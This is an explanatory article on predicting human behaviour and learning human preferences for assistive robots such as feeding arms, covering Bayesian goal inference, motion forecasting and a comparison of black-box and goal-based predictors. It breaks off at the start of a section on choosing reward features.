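# Predicting human behaviour and modelling human utilities in human-robot collaboration

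## What an assistive robot needs to know about the person it helps

Human-robot collaboration is the branch of robotics in which a person and a robot work on one task together. The robot may pass tools to a mechanic, carry one end of a table, or help someone who cannot eat, drink or wash alone. Robots of that last kind are called assistive robots, and their builders need to know what the person will do next and what the person wants from the outcome. A *behaviour model* predicts a person's next actions from the situation, and often from the robot's own plan. A *utility model* scores outcomes by how good they are for that person.

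Feeding shows why both questions are hard. About one million adults in the United States need help with eating, according to *Feel the Bite* (Jenamani, Stabile and colleagues, 2024). The paper's robot arm holds a utensil and places food inside the mouths of people who cannot lean forward to take it. The utensil can touch the person in four ways: the robot misjudges the distance and bumps the face, a muscle spasm drives the mouth against the utensil, the person guides it to a preferred spot with their tongue, or the person bites it. The right response depends on which of these is happening, and when. If a spasm jerks someone's head forward as the utensil approaches, a caregiver pulls the utensil back at once, but if the utensil is already in the mouth, the caregiver lets it move with the head to avoid injury. The robot fed 13 care recipients, though the software that tells the contacts apart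 was trained on 3,072 examples acted out by six people without mobility limitations.

That software works from the first tenth of a second after contact. To avoid a hard contact altogether, the robot needs a prediction before the utensil arrives. It also needs to predict the timing of the bite, which *WAFFLE* (2025) estimates with wearable sensors.

People differ just as much in what they want from the same machine. Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 care recipients for *FEAST*, two of whom helped to design the feeding robot. One, who has multiple sclerosis, prefers to lean forward for each bite. When eating in company, this person wants the arm to retract afterwards so that it does not block the view of a companion. The other has a spinal cord injury and very little neck movement, and needs the food placed inside the mouth. Interviewees also said their preferences change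 with their energy over the day and with their condition over the years.

One person often wants things that conflict. In a survey for *Balancing Efficiency and Comfort in Robot-Assisted Bite Transfer* (Belkhale, Gordon and colleagues, 2021), one participant asked for a comfortable angle, an arm that stays low, and speed. The paper defines separate cost functions for comfort and efficiency (the share of the food that ends up in the mouth), and users preferred the robot that balanced the two over one that maximised comfort alone.

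### The terms and their formulas

The *state*, $s$, is everything about the present that affects what happens next, such as where the fork is, how the person's head is turned and whether their mouth is open. In each state, the robot takes an *action* $a^R$ (for example, moving the fork two centimetres closer) and the person takes an action $a^H$ (for example, opening their mouth or turning away). The transition probability $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ is the chance that these actions in state $s$ lead to the next state $s'$.

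A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every state, $\pi(a \mid s)$. Engineers have to design the robot's policy. The person already has one, though only in the sense that they behave in some way, and a behaviour model is an estimate of that policy.

A *reward function* is the formal version of a utility: one number for each situation and pair of actions. Most work on robots writes it as a weighted sum,

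$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta) = \sum_i \theta_i \, \phi_i(s, a^H, a^R).$$

Each $\phi_i$ is a measurable feature, such as seconds elapsed or force on the lips. Each weight $\theta_i$ represents how much this person likes or dislikes that feature. Two people with different weights for the same features want different things.

The robot can see the fork and the face, but it cannot see $\theta$. It therefore keeps a *belief* $b(\theta)$, a probability for each candidate set of weights, and revises it by Bayes' rule whenever the person acts:

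$$b_{\text{new}}(\theta) \propto b(\theta) \, P(a^H \mid s, \theta).$$

Weights that made the observed action likely gain probability, and the others lose it. The rule needs a value for $P(a^H \mid s, \theta)$, the chance that a person with weights $\theta$ would act this way, and the usual source is the assumption of *noisily rational choice*:

$$P(a^H \mid s, \theta) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta \, Q(s, a^H; \theta)\big)}{\sum_{a} \exp\big(\beta \, Q(s, a; \theta)\big)}.$$

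Here $Q$ is the total reward the person can expect after taking that action, and $\beta$ is a rationality parameter. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) explains that a $\beta$ near zero describes someone who picks at random, and a very large $\beta$ describes someone who always picks a best option. Real people are in between. They choose better options more often, and make more mistakes when the options are close in value.

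An *assistance game* puts all of this together. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a game between a human and a robot with these parts:

$$\langle \mathcal{S}, \{\mathcal{A}^H, \mathcal{A}^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle.$$

They are the possible states, the two sets of actions, the transition probabilities, the possible weights with the reward function, the starting probabilities of states and weights, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Only the human sees $\theta$. Both players receive the same reward, and the best pair of policies maximises its expected sum:

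$$J(\pi^H, \pi^R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right].$$

The robot's reward is the person's reward. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that learns from watching someone in the morning that people want coffee should not start wanting coffee itself. It gains only when the person gets the coffee. Sharing the reward also means that the robot gains by finding out what the person wants, and the person gains by showing it, so the reward needs no extra term for asking or teaching.

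### Where the two models come from

The two questions developed in separate literatures. Work on anticipation in robot teams goes back to *Cost-Based Anticipatory Action Selection for Human–Robot Fluency* (Hoffman and Breazeal, 2007). In its simulated factory, a person brought the parts of a cart to a workbench while a robot fetched the tools to join them. The robot counted which tools had followed each arrangement of the workbench and turned the counts into probabilities. It then waited, fetched a tool early or put one back, whichever had the lowest expected time. With a simulated partner who always brought the same part next, waiting had the lowest expected time for the first four rounds, and fetching the tool early did from the fifth.

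The researchers then recruited 32 people and analysed the performance of 27. Thirteen worked with the anticipating robot and 14 with one that only reacted. People's fastest carts took significantly less time with the anticipating robot. The average time over ten carts was also shorter, but not significantly at the 95% level. The gain was clearer in how the work felt to people, who rated the anticipating robot's contribution to fluency at 5.7 out of 7, against 4.1 for the reactive one. The anticipating robot had no model of what its partner valued and only tried to save time, a goal the researchers had fixed in advance.

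The other line of research started from values. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, computes good behaviour from a reward function. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell posed the reverse problem of finding the reward function behind observed, optimal behaviour. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), used the weighted sum above for tasks such as driving, where a good driver can show how to trade one aim against another but would struggle to write the trade-off down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues credit two papers, from 2007 and 2008, with the move from assuming perfect demonstrators to assuming noisily rational ones.

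In all of these the machine watches and learns. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2007), it also helps. The assistant sees what a person does but not the person's goal, and picks actions that lower the total cost of reaching that goal. Fern and colleagues (2014) call this a hidden-goal problem in a longer article with the same title. The goal might be the dish someone means to cook or the folder someone is looking for. Their definition separates the person's policy from the reward function, and the policy "need not be optimal in any sense." The assistance game of 2016 widened the hidden goal to a hidden reward function and made the person a player who may act to teach the assistant.

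Research on predicting human behaviour is still largely separate from research on learning human preferences. Hoffman, Bhattacharjee and Nikolaidis (2023) left preference learning out of their review of prediction methods, *Inferring Human Intent and Predicting Human Action in Human–Robot Collaboration*, although they acknowledge that it clearly involves some inference of intention. They also warn that "intention" can mean a strategy, a choice of object or a preference, depending on the paper.

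### One bite, two people

Suppose a feeding robot can bring the fork to the mouth in two ways. The fast approach takes 4 seconds and makes the person flinch into a hard contact with probability 0.3. The slow one takes 8 seconds, and the probability falls to 0.05. Each second costs 1 point. A hard contact costs person A 10 points and person B, whose gums are sore, 40. (The numbers are invented, to keep the arithmetic visible.) The expected score of an approach is

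$$-(\text{seconds}) - (\text{probability of contact}) \times (\text{cost of contact}).$$

For A, the fast approach scores −4 − 0.3 × 10 = −7 and the slow one scores −8 − 0.05 × 10 = −8.5, so the robot should choose the fast approach. For B, the same calculation gives −16 for the fast approach and −10 for the slow one, so the robot should choose the slow approach. The behaviour model is the same in both cases, so the choice changes only because A and B have different values.

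A's values can stay the same while the prediction changes. On a day with more spasms, the fast approach leads to a hard contact with probability 0.6. This lowers its score for A to −10, below the score of the slow approach.

| Person | Chance of contact, fast approach | Fast | Slow | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | −7 | −8.5 | Fast |
| B | 0.3 | −16 | −10 | Slow |
| A | 0.6 | −10 | −8.5 | Slow |

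The two models combine in one inequality. If $p$ is the chance of contact on the fast approach and $c$ is the penalty for a contact, the fast approach is better exactly when $(p - 0.05) \times c < 4$. The left side is the expected penalty from the extra contacts, and the right side is the four seconds saved. The robot should switch to the slow approach above $p = 0.45$ for A and above $p = 0.15$ for B. If the true chance is 0.3, a predictor that estimates 0.4 harms neither of them, because the robot's choice stays the same. A predictor that estimates 0.1 still does A no harm, but it does B a good deal of harm because the robot wrongly chooses the fast approach.

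For deliberate choices, the robot can learn a person's reward weights and use a noisily rational choice model to predict behaviour from them, without needing a separate behaviour model. Suppose the robot starts with even odds on whether it is feeding A or B, offers both approaches, and the person picks slow. With $\beta = 1$, and a person who knows the contact probabilities, A would pick slow 18% of the time and B more than 99%, so the robot's belief that it is feeding B rises from 50% to about 85%. With $\beta = 0.1$, which represents a much noisier chooser, it rises only to 58%.

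Flinching is involuntary. B flinches as often as A, although each contact hurts B four times as much, and no set of reward weights explains this. A robot that treated flinches as choices would conclude that B hardly minds the fork, and would speed up.

Either model can therefore be wrong while the other is right. If a robot knows A's values but still assumes a 0.3 chance of contact on the bad day, it goes fast and A loses 1.5 points a bite. If it predicts contacts perfectly but assumes B has A's values, B loses 6 points a bite. Two errors can also cancel out. On A's bad day, a robot that believes the chance of contact is 0.3 and that each contact loses A 20 points scores fast at −10 and slow at −9, so it correctly goes slow. If an engineer then corrects only the second belief, the robot goes fast and A is worse off. Good behaviour at the table is therefore weak evidence that either model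 is sound.

The practical reason to keep the models separate is that each has its own test. Testing the prediction only requires counting what happened. Of the fast approaches to which the robot assigned a 0.3 chance of contact, about three in ten should end in contact. Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle (2026) run this kind of check in *When to Act*, on a system that predicts a person's next action in daily activities. The system's confidence was unreliable, but a correction applied after training cut the gap between its confidence and its actual accuracy by about a factor of ten, without making the predictions more or less accurate. The device then helps only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, and otherwise stays still.

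Testing the utility model requires asking the person, or watching their deliberate choices, in conditions where poor predictions and clumsy hardware cannot affect the answer. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) studies assistive robots for people with paralysis, and examines how fast a kitchen robot should move, how often it should announce what it is doing and how far away it should stay. A human operator secretly controlled the arm throughout, so that a reaction to a fumbled grasp would not be mistaken for a dislike of the robot's speed.

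Keeping the models separate also lets an engineer change one without changing the other. If a new muscle relaxant lowers B's chance of contact on the fast approach to 0.1, the engineer updates that number in the behaviour model, and the fast approach becomes the better choice though B's values haven't changed. If A has guests and is in less of a hurry, so that each second subtracts half a point, the engineer updates the utility model. With A's chance of contact still at 0.3, the fast approach now scores −5 and the slow one −4.5, so the robot should slow down even though A flinches as before.

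## Predicting what the person will do

The builder of a feeding robot first has to decide what its behaviour model should predict, because different parts of the robot need different predictions. The controller that keeps the fork off the person's teeth needs the position of their head half a second from now, in millimetres, updated many times a second. The software that decides when to load the fork needs the person's next action, such as opening their mouth or turning away. The choice between fork and cup depends on the person's goal, such as getting more food or a drink of water.

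These levels inform each other. A hand moving across the table could be going anywhere, but if the person has just finished chewing, it is probably going for the cup, and that guess narrows down the path the hand will take. *Joint Prediction of Human Motions and Actions in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Bulanti, Carfi and Mastrogiovanni, 2026) presents a model that uses this link in both directions. At every time step, the model gives each possible action a probability based on the action before it, and multiplies that by how well the latest movement fits. It also rules out impossible timings, such as two overlapping actions by the same hand. The most likely action then determines how the model forecasts the next positions. The researchers tested it on a simulated arm that makes nine kinds of reaching movement, which is much simpler than a person working in a kitchen. Most systems still predict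 at only one level.

### Movement over the next second

A motion forecaster takes a short recording of someone moving and predicts the movement that follows. Each frame is a skeleton, a list of three-dimensional positions for joints such as the wrists, elbows and neck. In *Adaptive Interaction Network for Human Motion Prediction During Human-Robot Collaboration*, Liu, Lin and Cui (2026) trained a forecaster to predict the motion of people working beside a robot. For recordings at 30 frames a second, it takes two seconds of motion and predicts the next second.

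The network first rewrites the path of each joint as a sum of slow and fast waves, because sensor jitter is mostly in the fast ones and is easier to suppress there. One branch then processes the person's motion and another the robot's. The branches exchange information at two scales. The fine scale covers details such as the gap between a hand and the gripper, and the coarse scale covers the overall pattern, such as whether the person and robot are approaching each other or moving apart. The network weights each scale according to the situation. It then estimates a rough path for the whole body, adjusts the individual joints around that path and turns the waves back into positions.

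Researchers score such forecasts by the average distance between the predicted position $\hat{x}_j$ and the actual position $x_j$ of each of the $J$ joints:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{J} \sum_{j=1}^{J} \lVert \hat{x}_j - x_j \rVert.$$

In kitchen recordings, where a robot arm stirs food and hands things over, the prediction error was 5.5 mm a tenth of a second ahead, 25.9 mm at half a second and 46.7 mm at one second. The one-second error is about the height of a wide-open mouth. The error for the head may be smaller, because these figures average over the whole upper body and heads usually move less than hands. A feeding robot could use the one-second forecast to start slowing down, but it would still need fresh camera images to guide the fork through the last few centimetres.

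The forecast often doesn't improve when the network also receives the robot's motion. Liu and colleagues ran their own network and seven others with and without the robot's motion, on three sets of recordings.

| Recordings | Their network, person only (mm) | Their network, person and robot (mm) | Other networks that got worse with the robot's motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen tasks with a robot arm | 27.88 | 27.30 | 5 of 7 |
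| Factory assembly with a robot arm | 50.49 | 49.35 | 2 of 7 |
| Encounters with a four-legged robot | 49.56 | 47.71 | 7 of 7 |

(Errors are averaged over the one-second forecast.) Adding information about the robot can make a forecaster worse, because it has to learn from limited data which of the robot's joints matter and when. Liu and colleagues think that a network with no part designed for this picks up interference instead. Their own gain is also small, and some of it may come from the modules that exchange information between the branches rather than from the robot's motion, since the person-only version of their network lacks both.

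Average errors also understate how far off forecasts are in the moments that matter most. For one type of collision with the four-legged robot, the forecast one second ahead was off by 209 mm, compared with 40 mm when people followed the robot in a circle and then avoided it. Abrupt stops and contacts are the hardest movements to forecast, and a spasm during feeding is that kind of movement.

A simple method can predict motion better than a deep network. *Human Motion Prediction for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Falqueto, Basei and colleagues, 2026) compared two deep networks with a much simpler method on recordings of assembly work. The simple method cuts past recordings into gestures, sorts them into 100 clusters and predicts that the current gesture will continue like the centre of the nearest cluster. Over about two seconds, its average error was 71.6 mm, against 100.8 and 111.3 mm for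 the networks. Assembly workers repeat their movements, which suits a method that looks up typical gestures, and the networks received only six frames of past motion. People also repeat their movements at meals, so this method is a sensible first thing to try there.

The forecasters in the table use, at most, the robot's past motion. A robot choosing between a fast and a slow approach needs a forecast for each plan. In the earlier example of two approaches to the mouth, the chance of a hard contact was 0.3 for the fast one and 0.05 for the slow one. A predictor that ignores the plan and learns from equal numbers of both will predict 0.175 for either. The fast approach then seems to save four seconds at no extra risk, so the robot chooses it every time, and person B, who has sore gums, loses 6 points a bite.

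### Working out the goal

A forecast of the next second does not settle whether the robot should pick up the fork or the cup. For that it needs the person's goal, and the standard tool is Bayes' rule, applied to a list of possible goals. Suppose the person wants either another bite or a drink, with equal probability, and then leans forward. People do this with probability 0.8 when they want a bite and 0.4 when they want a drink. (These numbers are invented too.) The robot's belief in "bite" becomes

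$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4} \approx 0.67.$$

If the person leans forward again, the same calculation starts from 0.67 and gives 0.80. A lean is twice as likely from someone who wants a bite as from someone who doesn't, so each lean doubles the odds that the person wants one, from 1:1 to 2:1 and then 4:1. The probability passes 95% on the fifth lean. This doubling assumes that each lean is separate evidence. If someone leans forward twice because their back is stiff, the two leans tell the robot very little about whether they want a bite.

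An engineer can estimate the probabilities 0.8 and 0.4 by counting actions in recordings, or derive them from how useful leaning forward is for each goal, assuming that the person's choices are noisily rational. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) give the robot many policies for each goal, each a valid way to reach it, and average over them.

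When two goals start with the same steps, a robot cannot tell them apart by watching those steps. If a movement has probability 0.8 under both goals, seeing it does not change their odds, however often the person repeats it. Ghose and colleagues built a cooking task with 30 recipes that overlap in this way. Salad and stew, for example, both need salt, onion, tomato, lettuce and cucumber. A robot that watches someone fetch all five still cannot tell which dish they are making, and by then it may have put the wrong pan on the stove.

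Their answer is to bring about situations in which the goals call for different actions. For a state $s$ and a history $H$ of what has happened so far, let $\bar{\pi}_{g}(a \mid s, H)$ be the probability that someone with goal $g$ takes action $a$ next. The disagreement among the goals is

$$M(s, H) = \sum_{i<j} D\big(\bar{\pi}_{g_i}(\cdot \mid s, H),\; \bar{\pi}_{g_j}(\cdot \mid s, H)\big),$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and the sum runs over all pairs of goals. A state whose $M$ exceeds a chosen threshold is a *Critical Decision Point*.

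One possible $D$ is the total variation distance, which is 0 when two goals lead to the same actions with the same probabilities and 1 when they never lead to the same action. The distance between "bite" and "drink" is 0.4 when the person can either lean forward or stay back. If the robot instead holds up the fork and the cup side by side, a person who wants a bite might look at the fork with probability 0.9, and one who wants a drink with probability 0.1. The distance is then 0.8, and one glance at the fork raises the robot's belief in "bite" from 0.5 to 0.9, a larger increase than two leans produced.

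To reach such states, the robot plans several moves ahead, alternating its own possible moves with the person's likely responses. It favours sequences in which its own actions suit many of the possible goals and the person's next action will show which goal they are pursuing. In the kitchen, it therefore fetches water, spoons and shared ingredients first. Neither partner can repeat a step or skip a turn, so the person soon has only steps left that reveal their goal. Once everything that salad and stew have in common is on the table, the person has to put the kale either in the bowl or in the pan.

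In simulation, a recipe took 18.7 steps on average if the robot made no mistakes, and the steering robot added 0.70 steps. A robot that always chose the action with the highest expected information gain added 7.02. An earlier version of Critical Decision Points, which ignored the history of the task, added 9.46. Bayesian Delegation, which updates its belief from what it observes and helps with the most likely goal, added 11.0. The information-gain robot took extra steps because it committed too early. In a trial with a physical robot arm, it fetched an onion for someone making a kale and tomato smoothie.

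Ghose and colleagues also tried the method on an opponent, in a game of hide-and-seek between two small wheeled robots. A researcher controlled the hider, which followed one of six secret routes. A seeker that simply closed in kept triggering an evasive manoeuvre that looked the same on every route. The seeker using the method showed itself to push the hider towards a Critical Decision Point, then moved out of view to watch which way it went. It caught the hider in 27 time steps on average, 24 fewer than the seeker that simply closed in.

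The cooking result depends heavily on the rule that nobody may skip a turn. A real cook could wait for the robot to finish fetching things, and the robot would then use up its shared steps without learning anything. The method also assumes that people make no mistakes and never change goals, and that the robot has the full list of goals. There were no outside participants. The simulated cooks followed the recipes exactly, and the human partner in the physical trials was one of the researchers.

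### Goals that change, and goals that nobody listed

A robot that uses Bayes' rule and assumes the person's goal is fixed is slow to recognise a change of mind. After five leans, the robot's odds are 32 to 1 that the person wants a bite. If the person has since had enough to eat and wants a drink, five equally strong signs of thirst only bring the odds back to even. Robots usually handle this by allowing for a possible change of goal before every update. With a 5% chance that the person has switched, odds of 32 to 1 fall to about 12 to 1 before the next movement arrives, so contrary evidence changes the robot's prediction sooner. However, the robot also loses confidence in conclusions that were right.

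A filter like this does not identify which earlier actions still count. In *I've Changed My Mind*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) try to detect when the goal changes and then decide which earlier actions to keep. Their robot keeps several subsets of the person's actions, each fitting a known recipe, and adds every new action to all of them. When none of the subsets fits a recipe, the robot infers that the goal has changed. It then discards old actions, starting with those that few recipes use, until the remaining actions and the new one fit a recipe together. For example, if someone making a berry smoothie puts yogurt in a glass instead of the blender, the berries still count towards a fruit parfait.

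The researchers simulated all 870 ordered pairs of different recipes with three kinds of cook. One kept the same goal, one switched goals once, and one switched once and made a mistake at each step with probability 0.1. When the cook switched, the robot identified the new goal sooner than a Bayesian filter that allows for goal changes. When the goal stayed fixed, both identified it at about the same time. A single trial with a real robot arm and a researcher gave the same result.

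The detection rule cannot detect a switch between two dishes until their steps differ. A slip that fits no recipe also looks the same as a change of mind. This ambiguity could be serious at a meal, where a person who turns away from the spoon may have finished eating or may be about to cough.

All of these methods choose from a predefined list of goals. If the person's real goal is missing, Bayes' rule still divides all the probability among the listed goals. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) do without this list in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*. The person makes a loose request, such as for something sweet and healthy, and begins to cook. A large language model proposes dishes that fit both the request and the actions so far, scores them, and revises the set after every step.

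The robot may also ask a question. It measures its uncertainty by the entropy of its belief,

$$H = -\sum_g p(g) \log p(g),$$

which is highest when all $n$ candidate goals are equally likely and then equals $\log n$. It asks when $H$ exceeds $C \log n$, where $C$ is the cost of an interruption. $C$ is high just after a question and falls steadily until it reaches a minimum. In the feeding example, the entropy is 92% of its maximum after one lean and 72% after two. With $C = 0.8$, the robot would ask "food or drink?" after the first lean, but if that moment had passed it would no longer ask after the second. It picks the question whose answers should lower the entropy most. "Warm or chilled?" is a good one if the candidates are oatmeal and parfait.

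In 967 simulated runs without a list of goals, the robot made 4.90 mistakes per meal when it could not ask questions. When it could ask questions and used the larger of two language models, it made 3.12 mistakes and asked roughly two questions per meal. The alternatives, including a version that used only the person's actions and one that used only dialogue, made between 11.4 and 13.4 mistakes. When the robot had the 30 recipes and a bank of ways to cook each one, it made 0.12 mistakes per meal without questions and none with them.

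A list is therefore worth having where one exists, as it does for a feeding robot with two bowls and a cup. Ghose and colleagues used language models from 2025, and current ones would probably narrow the gap. Speed is a separate problem, because their physical robot needed 12 to 14 seconds for each step, longer than the slow approach to the mouth in the earlier example. The simulated cooks also always gave helpful answers, and the physical trials involved three people from the research group.

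### Black-box and goal-based predictors

Engineers fit a *black-box predictor*, such as the motion forecasters above, directly to data, without assuming that the person pursues goals. A *goal-based predictor* assumes that the person is pursuing a goal or reward, and predicts the actions that would achieve it. In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction), Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) ran an early controlled comparison of the two. Both the robot and the human in their driving simulation were programs, so the researchers knew exactly how the simulated person made decisions.

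On a three-lane road, the robot car starts in the middle lane and the human's car starts behind it, in the middle or left lane. Two trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes, so the robot has to move left. It does best by merging in front of the human, who will slow down to make room. It can also wait for the human to pass and then merge behind, which is safe but loses time. The researchers chose this layout because the right decision depends on forecasting how the human will respond to the robot. In an earlier version of the task, the robot came up from behind to make the human move over, and almost any wrong forecast still led to the right plan.

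Both predictors take the robot's plan as an input. Let $u_R$ be the robot's next few actions and $u_H$ the human's. The black-box predictor is a neural network $f$ that maps the recent past, the current state and the robot's plan to a forecast:

$$u_H = f(\text{history}, s, u_R).$$

The goal-based predictor looks for the plan that would earn the human the most reward,

$$u_H^*(u_R; \theta) = \arg\max_{u_H} \mathcal{R}_H(s, u_H, u_R; \theta),$$

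where $\mathcal{R}_H$ adds up a weighted sum of features over the coming steps. The features are distance from the other car, position in the lane, forward progress, smooth control and staying on the road. The robot learns the weights $\theta$ from recorded driving by inverse reinforcement learning, the reverse problem that Ng and Russell posed. The formula assumes that the human knows the robot's plan, which Swamy and colleagues admit is a very strong assumption.

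Both predictors started from recordings of the human driving alone. The robot with the goal-based predictor already merged in front of the human after training on these alone. The predictor's formula contained a term for keeping away from other cars, and the first round of training had left that term with some weight, so it predicted that the human would slow down for a car in their lane. The black-box predictor's examples included no other cars for the human to react to, so its forecast hardly changed with the robot's plan, and the robot using it let the human pass.

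The researchers then added recordings in which the robot drove past the human at a constant speed. The human reacted a little in these, and the goal-based predictor improved. The black-box predictor could not extrapolate from these mild reactions to the strong one that the merge required. Letting the robot collect new data from its own driving did not help either. The robot stayed behind the human, so none of the new data showed the human making room. The retrained network still did not predict that the human would, and the robot stayed behind again.

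The black-box predictor caught up only when it had about ten times as much data and the researchers added examples of the best possible driving, which they could compute because they had programmed the simulated human. A robot that learned by trial and error, with no model of the human, used several orders of magnitude more data and still performed much worse.

The same problem arises at the table. A robot that has only ever approached slowly has no examples of how this person reacts to a fast approach, and it won't get any by serving more meals slowly. Trying a few fast approaches would provide examples, but would subject the person to hard contacts. The goal-based predictor has the advantage that it can extrapolate, but only as well as its features allow. Swamy and colleagues point out that it could also have got stuck if it had started from a different point and been given data in which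 nobody reacted.

They then made the goal-based predictor wrong on purpose, by changing the human in eight ways and leaving the predictor's assumptions alone:

- Three of the new humans planned differently. One had blind spots, one swerved away at the first hint that the robot was entering its lane, and one looked only a single step ahead.
- Three had different preferences. One minded cars in front and behind more than cars alongside, one accelerated and turned more gently, and one disliked having a car in its blind spot.
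- One drove slowly and stopped in a panic whenever another car came close behind.
- One was aggressive and wanted to stay ahead of the robot.

The goal-based predictor still gave the robot a better start in every case. With enough data, the black-box predictor caught up in most cases but never overtook it. The goal-based predictor's advantage did not come from accurate forecasts. With the aggressive human, it wrongly predicted that the other car would slow down a lot, so the robot pushed in front. The robot's planner looked only five steps ahead. Pushing in was worse than waiting over those five steps but earned more reward over the whole drive, so the wrong forecast made up for the planner's short horizon. With the black-box predictor and the same planner, the robot waited and earned less reward.

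Two errors cancelled each other out here, as they did for person A on a bad day, so better forecasts alone would have lowered this robot's score. The score is also somewhat suspect, because the winning robot forced its way in front of a driver who was trying to prevent it. Swamy and colleagues expect black-box predictors to perform better in general once they have enough data of the right kind, but they say that their experiment does not show which type to use.

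A goal-based predictor can also forecast well with the wrong weights. For example, its weights may imply that a driver doesn't care about other cars when the driver actually has a blind spot. This does little harm if the robot uses the weights only for prediction, but it becomes a serious problem if the robot treats them as the person's values, as a later section discusses.

### Partners trained on a copy of a person

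In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) asked whether a robot needs a human model at all, a more basic question than Swamy and colleagues' about which kind it should have. At the time, the best game-playing programs trained largely by *self-play*, meaning against copies of themselves. They had beaten human experts at Go and StarCraft without ever playing against a person during training.

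Self-play is safer in a contest than in a collaboration. If a program assumes its opponent will play perfectly, the opponent's mistakes can only help it. In a collaboration, the same assumption about a partner may lead the program to choose the option that scores highest if both do their part, and to get the worst result when the partner does something else. In a small example from the paper, the program plans for 8 points and gets 1.

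The researchers tested this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait, pour the soup into a dish and deliver it, as often as they can. Some of the five kitchens are so cramped that the cooks block each other, and in others they have to pass things across a counter. The researchers recorded pairs of people playing and used half of the recordings to train a *cloned* human, a network that copies what people did in each situation. They trained a second clone on the other half and used it as the simulated human in the tests. They then trained one artificial cook by self-play and another to work with the first clone.

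The self-play cooks did very well with each other but much worse with the simulated human. The cook trained with the clone did better with the simulated human in these kitchens. In one kitchen, the self-play cook used only the top pot. When its partner started filling the bottom one, it stood at the top pot and waited for a soup that the partner was not going to collect.

Sixty people then played, each with one type of cook. The advantage was smaller than in simulation. The cook trained with the clone scored higher than the self-play cooks in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two, where the clone was a poor model of how people play. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people narrowed the gap by learning where the self-play cook would not change course and getting out of its way. If so, the score doesn't reflect the effort people put into adapting.

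A human model can also do harm. In one experiment, a planner computed its actions on the assumption that its partner would behave exactly like one of the two clones. The planner did well when its partner was that clone. When its partner was the other clone, it got stuck in loops and could do much worse than with a correct model. Both clones came from the same group of players in the same kitchens, so they probably differed less from each other than either did from a real person.

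Both studies are now seven years old, and later work has changed how to interpret them. Carroll and colleagues had considered whether training with a clone helps because it exposes the cook to more varied situations, rather than because the clone resembles people, but they thought this unlikely. Two years later, *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse et al., 2021) trained an Overcooked partner with a varied group of self-play cooks, including early versions that still played badly. This partner scored higher with real people than one trained with a cloned human, and people preferred it. Varied training can therefore provide much of the benefit that Carroll and colleagues credited to human data, at least in a game where all players share a goal, but it cannot show a feeding robot how a particular person moves their head.

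Better data improved black-box prediction. Swamy and colleagues had suggested recordings of people interacting with each other, which contain the strong reactions that their robot never provoked. Kedia and colleagues (2024) used such data in *InteRACT*. They trained a network on pairs of people to predict one person's intentions from the other's actions, then adjusted it with a small amount of human-robot data. It predicted better than networks that ignored the robot. The two kinds of predictor can also be combined. The open-ended cooking robot reasons about goals, but a black-box language model supplies them. A comparison of eight human models in Minecraft, covered under the robot's choice of actions, is also relevant to choosing between them.

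### Signs that a predictor is failing

A robot can have a high belief in one goal even when the person's actual goal is not on its list. Suppose the person turns towards the window because they want it closed, and the robot's list contains only "bite" and "drink". If turning that way has probability 0.02 under "bite" and 0.005 under "drink", the belief in "bite" rises from 0.5 to 0.80, as it did after two leans. The warning sign is a low denominator in Bayes' rule, which is the total probability the model assigned to the person's movement. It is about 0.01 here, compared with 0.6 for the first lean. Software usually computes this number and then discards it. An engineer should log it, and the robot should stop or ask when it stays low for several movements in a row.

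Another check, which takes a few minutes and needs no new data, is to give the predictor the same situation twice, once with a fast approach as the robot's plan and once with a slow one. If the person flinches at fast approaches but the two forecasts are nearly the same, the predictor isn't using the plan, like the black box that stayed behind the other car. It also helps to list the plans that the robot has never carried out with this person, because a low average error doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate for those plans.

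A robot should not act on a belief that keeps changing, even if the belief is often right. In the open-ended runs of Ghose and colleagues, the robot that used only actions first guessed the dish correctly 23% of the way through the meal and made its last wrong guess at 77%. For more than half of the meal, its guesses were too unstable to justify starting to cook, even when they were correct.

A predictor's confidence should also fall when its sensor data gets worse. Bulanti and colleagues added noise to the recorded movements of their simulated arm, and the forecasts became less accurate and more scattered. They argue that a predictor should pass this uncertainty on to the robot, so that it can keep a larger distance and take more time. A builder can test this by dimming the lights or covering part of the camera's view. If the predictor's confidence does not fall, its probabilities are not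 safe to plan with, even if they passed a calibration check in good light.

Errors should be counted separately for collisions, spasms and sudden stops. The predictor should also have to beat a simple baseline, such as the clustering method of Falqueto and colleagues or the assumption that the person will stay still. A network that cannot beat either baseline on this person's own recordings should not steer a fork.

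Some failures show up only when a person and the robot act together. The planner that Carroll and colleagues tested got stuck in repetitive loops, and their self-play agents kept bumping into people until the people gave way. Similarly, a feeding robot might offer the same spoonful again and again, or a person might learn to hold their head still in an awkward position because the robot misses otherwise. The second failure is easy to overlook because the person's effort reduces the predictor's error.

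## Learning what the person values

The robot has to learn the weights in a person's reward function from what the person does or says. These weights determine, for example, whether the person would give up four seconds to avoid a hard contact. The designer first chooses the features and one or more sources of evidence. The robot then revises its belief about the weights as evidence arrives, and decides when to ask a question.

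### Choosing the features

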